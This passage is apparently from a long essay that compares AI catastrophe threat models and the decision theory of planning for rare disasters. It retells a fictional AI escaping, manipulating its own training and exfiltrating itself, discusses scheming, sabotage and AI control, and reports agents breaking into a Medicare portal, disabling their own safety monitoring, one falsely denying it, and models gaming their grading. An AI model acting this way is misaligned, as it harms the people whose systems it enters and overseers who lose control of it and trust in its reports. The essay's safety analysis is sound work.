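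The group also looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. It concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than one would expect from their arguments, but still disagree about how hard alignment is. But a scenario that everyone finds plausible may not be the most likely one. One critic replied that power-seeking isn't needed to explain deception, because training on human ratings already favours answers that fool the raters. On this view, Christiano's "whimper" scenario is a better guess about what happens by default.

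Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a dramatic story about a power-seeking AI called Sable in their 2025 book. As Boaz Barak retells it in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. Finally, it uses robots or nanotechnology to pursue its goals, making Earth uninhabitable for humans in the process.

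Yudkowsky and Soares offer the plot as an illustration. They are confident that building superintelligence would normally lead to a takeover that kills everyone, as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* indicates, but they consider this particular story improbable. A flaw in the virus plan would barely weaken their argument, as with the biological weapon in AI 2027, because they would expect a superhuman AI to find a better plan.

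### Many causes at once

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used to expect something like Christiano's stories of 2019, with scheming playing a larger part earlier on. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes what he came to expect instead. In this scenario, companies can align AI well enough to make it enormously useful, but nobody knows how to align superintelligence. At least three companies are within six months of one another. Going from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, fast enough to put everyone under pressure but slow enough that people still make the decisions. AI systems regularly misbehave, and even scheme, but never badly enough for anyone to stop using them.

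Then many dangers become serious at about the same time. A war could break out over who leads in AI, someone could engineer a pandemic, a company or a country could seize power, or an AI could go rogue. Everyone's behaviour makes sense given the pressure they are under, and one of the dangers ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn calls this "my median scenario for catastrophe, not my median scenario overall", an unusually clear statement of which failure is most likely.

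Barak's essay of July 2026 describes a similar scenario, the "hot mess", which combines milder versions of four kinds of disaster: misuse by terrorists or states, loss of control over AI, a few people taking power, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries. An accident can destroy trust without being catastrophic. A backlash against AI might block self-driving cars and medical uses while armies press ahead with autonomous weapons. Nuclear powers might fear that AI will soon make their arsenals useless and be tempted to use them before it does. Barak compares the hot mess to the First World War, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict.

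Christiano suspected something similar in 2021. At the end of his tidier story, he doubted that society would be as competent as the story assumed and mentioned a "likely family of stories" in which everything is a mess much earlier, with AIs committing fraud everywhere while the systems for correcting it break down. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also expect most real risks to combine misuse, misalignment and the effects of AI on social systems. This agreement is some evidence for the view, but these writers read one another, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. It is also easy to find many causes for any disaster after it has happened.

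A messy catastrophe has the best claim to be the most likely kind, but it is also the hardest to plan for because it gives little guidance. Hobbhahn finds his own scenario unsatisfying for this reason. He would prefer a single decisive event because he could work backwards from it to the few problems that matter most. He proposes "triage mode", in which people who share his short timelines drop any project that has no clear way to make a difference within a year. Barak adds that measures against one danger can increase another. If only governments and trusted companies may use the best models, terrorism becomes harder, but power becomes more concentrated.

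### Scheming or slop

Hobbhahn and Cotra both include scheming in the catastrophes they describe. In 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that scheming deserves much less attention. He criticized AI control, a field that tries to keep early powerful AIs from causing disasters even if they are scheming, because he thought it addressed only a small part of the risk.

In Wentworth's simplified picture, early transformative AI, at roughly human level, speeds up research. Superintelligence comes later, and it probably kills or disempowers everyone unless people have first solved some hard technical problems. A company asks its early AI to solve them. Without trying to deceive anyone, the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer, because testing it would mean building a superintelligence. The company's alignment team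 has spent its time on weaker systems and doesn't see the flaw. The company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

The story has many variants. The AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. They may ask it to criticize its own proposal and receive a convincing but flawed argument. Managers may want only the appearance of safety work. Or the team may learn that the AI isn't scheming and take this as proof that its answers are right. Wentworth called the story the "median" path to doom and said he extrapolated it from how the major companies already behave. He considered 2 to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but thought most of the danger lay elsewhere.

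Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, accepted this as a reasonable account of the field's limits, but it did not convince him that the field should get less than about 20% of all safety research. Stopping an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him, and he thought anyone who wanted to ignore the problem had the burden of proof. He admitted that he had not justified a numerical estimate of its importance in detail. He also favoured work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, which is Wentworth's concern, but he considered it a separate problem.

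The two may not disagree about which failure is more likely, since a field can deserve a fifth of the effort even if it addresses a minority of the risk. They differ mainly on how much it helps to survive the early danger, which depends on how large the later danger is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an early AI schemes and wins, and that if it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that slop leads to disaster later. The total risk is 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%. Eliminating the scheming lowers this by only 5 points, to 50%, because slop would still lead to disaster in half of the cases where scheming was prevented. Eliminating the slop lowers it by 45 points, to 10%. If the later danger is only 10%, the total risk is 19%, and eliminating either one lowers it by 9 points. Wentworth's conclusion is therefore strong for people who think superintelligence is as hard to align as he does, but weak for people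 who are more hopeful.

The two paths can also overlap. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, suggested in the same discussion that a scheming AI would be more likely to hold back on safety research than on research that makes AI more capable. Its bad work might then look like slop. Another participant doubted this, because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to the scheming AI as to humans.

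One advantage of slop as a threat model is that it's familiar. Most people who use AI have seen plausible answers that were wrong. But AI systems have become much better at some kinds of research. Barak mentions an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. This is only weak evidence against Wentworth's argument, because mathematicians can check a proof, and his argument is about problems where nobody can check the answer in time.

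### What 272 experts expect

Another way to look for the most likely catastrophe is to survey experts. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the others' reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts estimated severity only for the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each one.

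For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. "Negligible" meant minor injuries at most, and "minor" meant injuries but no deaths. The middle level, "substantial", meant for example 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparable such as permanent authoritarian rule. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

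| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The risk closest to Carlsmith's and Cotra's threat models, AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, had a chance of about 17%, or 9% with pragmatic measures.

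The experts also put considerable probability on the middle of the scale. For dangerous capabilities, they put 21.5% of their points on level 5. The overall average was 3.49, so the other 78.5% must average about 3.1, slightly above "substantial" harm. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end.

The table also shows that average severity can hide the worst cases. False information has almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe. Averaging severity levels treats every step as equal, although the step from 1 to 2 may mean a few serious injuries and the step from 4 to 5 may mean millions of deaths.

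A wave of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic on this scale, so none of this amounts to a 20% chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, and produced probabilities of catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. We can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and would tend to occur together.

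The survey doesn't single out a likeliest catastrophe either. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are practically tied, and an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon would belong in both categories. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Competitive dynamics is more a race that makes other disasters likelier, as in Hobbhahn's scenario, than a disaster of its own. The spread of answers fits the expectation of a catastrophe with many causes, but dividing risk into 24 overlapping categories would probably have produced a spread anyway.

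### What observed misbehaviour shows

Some evidence now comes from the behaviour of real AI systems. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A few days after the count reached 19, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied what it had done (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence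 but had no satisfying explanation.

The count of 19 is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. It includes only what OpenAI found and chose to publish, and the rate would be far lower if the agents had done ten billion tasks than if they had done ten thousand. The agents' goals are more informative.

According to Barak, the failures of current models stay related to the task, a pattern he calls "bounded misalignment". He argues that the pattern has held even though today's models can already carry out long plans, as shown by the unit-distance result, whose summarized reasoning ran to 125 pages. He acknowledges that he doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the dominant kind.

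OpenAI's monitoring cases partly fit the description. An agent too eager to finish its work might well remove whatever slows it down. The false denial fits less well, because lying about a finished action doesn't help with the task, but it could be an ordinary false statement of the kind language models often produce. A scheming AI would also have reasons to weaken monitoring and lie about it, so the behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

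The absence of clear scheming is also evidence against it, but its strength depends on how well schemers would hide. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that current models scheme, and a 50% chance that investigators would have caught them by now if they did. Finding nothing should then lower the first estimate to about 11%. If the chance of catching them were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

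Even if Barak is right, the evidence shifts probability from some catastrophes to others more than it lowers the total. The scenarios with Sable, Alex and Christiano's influence-seekers all require an AI with its own long-term goal, but the whimper, Wentworth's slop and the hot mess don't. In these, AI that is only somewhat misaligned does great damage because people rely on it for too much. Barak himself says bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, and his main example is AI that helps develop the next AI.

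Christiano is much more pessimistic than he was in 2021. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Measurable goals were also the problem in his 2019 post, but there they led to a slow decline instead of a takeover within a few years.

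Christiano didn't attach a number to "high". A 20% chance of takeover would be high by any normal safety standard, yet the most likely single future might still be one without a takeover. But anyone who agrees with him must regard takeover as more than a tail risk, and for them a threat model about it describes a danger of the next few years. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was still low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This doesn't contradict Christiano's view, since those capabilities are growing quickly. Barak and Christiano both see models that take shortcuts and game their tests. Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce such misalignment, while Christiano thinks there is a high risk that it ends in a takeover.

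## The expected-value argument for planning around rare disasters

Even someone who shares Barak's optimism can have a reason to plan for a takeover. The reason comes from expected value, and the argument has four premises:

1. Some unlikely worlds hold far larger losses than the likely ones.
2. The probability of these worlds is not negligible.
3. Effort can change what happens in them.
4. Effort should go where probability times loss times change is largest.

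Even if the first three premises are true, a more likely world could have the largest product. The argument therefore supports a threat model about a rare disaster only once somebody estimates the numbers.

### Large losses and fat tails

The usual case for the first premise comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and only the second war rules out everything people might do in that time. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war.

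In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live or whether they exist yet. Toby Ord, another philosopher, reasons similarly in *The Precipice* (2020) but doesn't think the risk is small. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

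Bostrom argues against always preparing for the worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so a planner who looked only at the worst case would have to assume that we are all about to die, and the best policy would be to enjoy the time we have left.

Large losses matter less if their probability falls faster than their size grows. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this race for climate change. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability distributions for how much the Earth warms when greenhouse gases double. Both have a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C. One is the bell curve, which has a thin tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster. The other is a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, so the probability falls only as a power of the temperature.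 The bell curve gives a 0.00007% chance of 10 °C or more and the Pareto distribution gives 1.4%, about 20,000 times as much. (Weitzman chose these curves as an illustration, and they aren't current climate estimates.)

In this Pareto distribution, each doubling of the temperature divides the probability by about eight. If each doubling makes the damage four times as large, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the previous doubling, and the total approaches a limit. If the damage becomes eight times as large, every doubling adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

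We rarely know whether a tail is fat or thin, because most evidence comes from the middle of the distribution, where the two curves look alike. Someone who gives each curve a 50% chance should put the probability of 10 °C at 0.7%. That is half the fat-tailed figure but 10,000 times the thin-tailed one, so the fat-tailed curve largely determines the average.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that ignorance can itself produce a fat tail. A bell curve of known width has a thin tail, but if we have to estimate the width from limited data, allowing for our uncertainty about it produces a curve with a fat tail. By Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the amount worth paying to avoid disaster can then grow without limit. Economists can prevent this by capping the worst possible loss, but their answer then depends heavily on the cap. Weitzman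 listed "runaway rogue computers" among the other threats that might work this way.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem does not account for what a policy can change. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence.

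He suggests a test for whether a tail matters to a decision. Suppose a building code covers earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, and on that basis requires houses to be 100 metres from a fault. We can repeat the analysis with a threshold of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance hardly changes, we can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rarer earthquakes dominate the decision. A laboratory could test its threat models the same way, by checking whether adding rarer scenarios still changes its safety plans.

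Humanity can't lose more than its whole future, so the expected loss from AI is finite. But Weitzman's practical problem remains, since the estimate may depend mostly on the worst outcomes, which nobody has experienced.

### An example with three worlds

Suppose the future will be one of three worlds, each with its own possible disaster. A unit of effort lowers the chance of that disaster by a different amount in each:

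| World | Probability | Loss | Cut in the chance of loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.70 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The next unit of effort should go to the middle world. The rare world has the lowest priority, although it accounts for most of the expected loss. If each disaster is certain to happen when nobody acts, the rare world contributes 5 units of expected loss, the middle world 2.5, and the likely world 0.7. If the rare world is the actual one, a unit of effort prevents 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 units of loss, more than in either of the other worlds and twice as much as in the middle world. But the middle world is five times as likely, so effort spent on it prevents 2.5 times as much expected loss.

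Now suppose researchers find a better method, and a unit of effort in the rare world cuts the chance of loss by 0.01 instead of 0.002. The product rises to 0.05, twice the likely world's, even though the disaster is no worse and no more likely than before. Choosing by stakes alone (the rare world both times) or by probability alone (the likely world both times) would have missed this change.

The break-even point is a cut of 0.005, or 2.5 times the original figure. An error in the loss by the same factor would also change the ranking, and errors of this size are small for quantities that nobody has measured.

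### When probabilities are tiny

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to absurd results if the probabilities are tiny enough. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to bring back ten times the money the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the chance of repayment is perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, and Pascal refuses again because he thinks so large a payment is much less likely.

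The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion. Because this figure covers every promise, he can't lower the probability as the promise grows. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal gives up his wallet.

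Philosophers call the general view behind his choice fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also applies the idea to disasters, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

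Hayden Wilkinson accepts that this is counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still, and we can go on like this. After about 700,000 steps the probability of saving anyone is below one half, and after about 14 million it is below one in a million. If every step is an improvement, the gamble at that point is still better than saving one life for certain.

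Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to choose between gambles with such probabilities and values has one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, requiring us to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. It may be timid, allowing us to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, allowing A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

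People who reject fanaticism often put an upper limit on how much value can count, so additional lives matter less as the total nears the limit. But then the right decision today might depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nobody can affect them now. Wilkinson considers this much harder to accept than fanaticism, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he defends the argument against later objections. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism completely also conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that every possible outcome could be better or worse. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead responds to the paradox by giving up on decision theory. He calls it a tool that breaks when values are huge, and says we can put it aside without being irrational.

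Most arguments about AI don't need an answer to this puzzle, because researchers who work on AI risk usually put the risk at 1% or more, and many say at least 10%. Societies already prepare for much smaller risks, and few people consider this a case of Pascal's mugging. Airlines train pilots for an engine failure just after take-off, which most of them will never experience. Astronomers look for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact in a given century may be below one in a million.

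This reply covers the probability of a catastrophe, but two other probabilities in the argument may be much smaller. One is the chance that a particular person's work makes the difference. Suppose 10,000 people can together lower P(doom) from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. If doom means the death of all eight billion people now alive, each worker still saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the work is easy to justify without counting future generations.

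The other is the chance that humanity's future will be as large as Bostrom's calculation assumes. If a project is worthwhile only because someone multiplies a minute chance of success by 10^16 or more future lives, the comparison with Pascal's mugger is fair. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who tries to get a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint. He no longer needs to claim magic powers, because he can use plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action changes it.

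Some rare threat models are likely enough to justify planning for them, but others are not. A one-in-a-thousand scenario is an ordinary risk by the standards of aviation. But if a scenario needs twenty independent conditions, each with a 10% chance, its probability is 10^−20, and planning for it only because extinction would be so terrible repeats the reasoning of Pascal's wager.

### When nobody can check the probabilities

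An estimate of 1% is not much use if the true probability could just as well be 0.01%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no such theory for technology and politics. The third is for forecasters to use their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

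Their main evidence is a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and successful forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them at 12% or above and a quarter at 0.25% or below. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. The medians may well have moved after four more years of rapid progress in AI, but they show how far apart informed people can be after a long discussion. They differ by a factor of eight, while in the three-world example a factor of 2.5 in the loss or in the effect of effort was enough to change the ranking.

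A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare risks are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. They also suspect that the people who estimate such risks are unusually worried to begin with, as Saeri and colleagues suspected of the respondents to their own survey.

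The From the New World blog post *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* similarly criticizes people for treating 1% as the minimum probability of an unprecedented disaster. Probabilities can be much lower. For example, twenty fair coins tossed independently have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all landing on heads. But we don't know that the risk from AI has such a simple structure.

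Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg also gave a general reason in 2010 to distrust very low risk estimates, which Bostrom uses in his case for reducing existential risk. If an argument gives a disaster a tiny probability, most of the actual risk may come from the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a safety analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. The total probability is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate.

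The possibility of error matters much less for someone whose P(doom) is already 10%, because a flaw in their reasoning could make the true risk either higher or lower. For small probabilities it causes a new difficulty, because the same appeal to error can support far-fetched claims. Bostrom's mugger reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible" to get him to admit a probability above zero. Planners also can't do much with the possibility of error, because they don't know what the error is. It may justify general precautions, such as monitoring AI systems and being able to shut them down, but not a threat model about one particular mechanism.

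Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. Anyone who allows for this possibility, as Bostrom recommends, has to guess how likely it is.

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number still estimate a risk's probability when they call it "negligible", but in a word that readers will interpret differently. Numbers also make it easier to see how opinions change with the evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting in general, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of political events, where forecasters can build up a record.

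Their own objection is limited to public policy. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, and they don't think a guess about extinction is good enough. They say forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers. A laboratory has to decide which dangers to test for even if it has no reliable probabilities, and a foundation has to decide which projects to fund. These organizations should check how their decision changes across the whole range of estimates and be suspicious of a plan that depends on one exact figure.

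Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high. Weitzman's argument goes further. He imagines that one adviser tells you not to insure your house because such houses rarely burn down, while another recommends full coverage. Even if both seem equally credible, choosing between them at random would be a mistake, because being wrong costs far more without insurance than with it.

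The comparison works well when the insurance is cheap, as with testing models or preparing for emergencies. It works less well for a ban on AI development. A ban would have large costs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would probably make catastrophe more likely. Weitzman himself says we have to count the dangers of a remedy as well.

### How much is at stake

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the first premise, that the losses are enormous. Harris's *Summary* describes a surprising result from Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward", that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

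Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century has the same risk r of ending in an existential catastrophe. If we survive this century, we can expect to survive 1/r centuries in total, counting this one, with a combined value of v/r. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f reduces it by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Even if we remove this century's risk completely, we gain only the value of one century, because the risk in later centuries stays the same.

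The gain is larger if life keeps improving. Suppose the present century has value v, each later century is worth v more than the one before, and the risk per century is r. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v/r. Eliminating the risk for this century is worth five times the value of the present century if r is 20%, and 500 times if r is 0.2%. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous therefore has less reason to believe in astronomical stakes, unless they expect the danger to pass.

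Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* begins with Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives and is part of a series on how people have inflated such estimates. Humanity would have to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, to reach that number. An even chance of surviving that long requires an average risk per century of no more than about one in 14 million. Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 is more than two million times higher.

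The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous time. If the risk is 20% this century and only 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century gives us an expected 1,000 more centuries. If every century is equally valuable, lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk in every later century is also 20%. People who expect the risk to fall often cite AI. They hope that an aligned superintelligence would help prevent other disasters, or that people would settle on other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Either might happen, but advanced AI might also help people invent new weapons and make later centuries more dangerous, so the reply depends on a forecast about the very distant future.

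One can also defend work on AI risk without appealing to the distant future. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would justify a great deal of effort. But leaving out future generations can change which disaster should come first. If we count only people alive today, extinction is eight times as bad as a disaster that kills a billion people, so if effort is equally effective against both, extinction should come first only if it is more than an eighth as likely. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives and assume that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster, extinction should come first even if it is only a millionth as likely.

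## Working where effort changes the outcome: how hard alignment might be

The three-world example used arbitrary values for leverage (the effect of a unit of effort in a given world), and changing one of them moved the rare world from last place to first. When worlds differ in how hard alignment is, we can choose these values a little less arbitrarily, because a simple curve relates leverage to the chance of success.

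### The logistic success curve

The curve gets its name from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried that someone might trick the drones into handing out money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, arguing that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

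Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points to the chance. If the odds against Mr. Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, a few tips might make them five times better, or 200,000 to 1, and his chance would still round to 0.0%. A project that starts with a 15% chance is much more worth helping, because the same fivefold improvement would raise its chance to 47%.

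Buck Shlegeris applies the idea to alignment in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Let p be the progress people have made on alignment by the time they need it, and d the difficulty of the problem on the same scale. Humanity's chance of success is then

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − d)))

If progress equals difficulty, S is 50%. Each further unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by e, which is about 2.7. The slope of the curve is S(1 − S), so a small amount of extra progress raises the chance of success by S(1 − S) times that amount. This slope is the leverage:

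| Chance of success | Leverage | Compared with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 3/4 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 1/3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | about 1/25 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | about 1/250 |

A little more progress hardly helps when the chance of success is 1%, because the problem is so far out of reach, or when it is 99%, because people will almost certainly succeed anyway. Nobody has measured p or d, so the curve is a way to organise guesses about alignment, and its exact shape is an assumption.

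### Leaving the likeliest world in opposite directions

We decide where to work by multiplying each world's probability by its leverage. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% probability to a world where alignment has a 1% chance of success, and 5% to a world where it has a 50% chance. The likely world scores 0.90 × 0.0099 = 0.0089, and the unlikely one scores 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The researcher should therefore work on the unlikely world, even though it is probably not the real one.

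This argument is strongest for people with extreme expectations. If the most likely world has a 1% chance of success, a world with even odds is better to work on if it is more than about a twenty-fifth as likely. If the most likely world has a 10% chance of success, the even-odds world has to be more than a third as likely, and many people would not consider it that likely.

The same calculation works for optimists. Here are two researchers with opposite expectations:

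| Chance of success in this world | Optimist's probability | Probability × leverage | Pessimist's probability | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 0.0084 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.0250 | 10% | 0.0250 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | 85% | 0.0084 |

The optimist's P(doom) is 11% and the pessimist's is 89%, but both should work on the world where the odds are even. Shlegeris therefore advises optimists to focus on a world that is worse than they expect, and pessimists on one that is better.

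MIRI may be an example of the pessimist's choice. Its leaders think alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2024 the institute announced that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research. Its plans now depend more on governments acting than on a technical breakthrough. A world where governments act is better than the one its leaders expect, though they may have shifted priorities simply because they concluded that their research wasn't working.

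Knowing P(doom) is not enough to decide where to work. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Suppose for simplicity that all of this risk comes from failed alignment. If the chance of success is 75% however hard alignment turns out to be, leverage is 0.19 in every world, and there is no reason to focus on any world other than the most likely one. But 25% could also mean that alignment is certain to fail in a quarter of worlds and certain to succeed in the rest, in which case leverage is zero in every world and extra work achieves nothing.

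If S is the chance of success in a given world and S̄ is its average across worlds, then average leverage equals S̄(1 − S̄) minus the variance of S. For a given S̄, a little general progress is therefore worth less when the chance of success varies more between worlds, and it matters more to find the worlds where that chance is near one half.

### Conditioning on a convenient world

People who work on an unlikely world can easily start to assume that it is the real one. Amber does this in the drone dialogue. She has almost no chance if Coral is right, so she suggests that she should "condition on everything you say being false", since she could only win in a world where Coral is wrong. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness", because the unlikely assumptions build up very fast.

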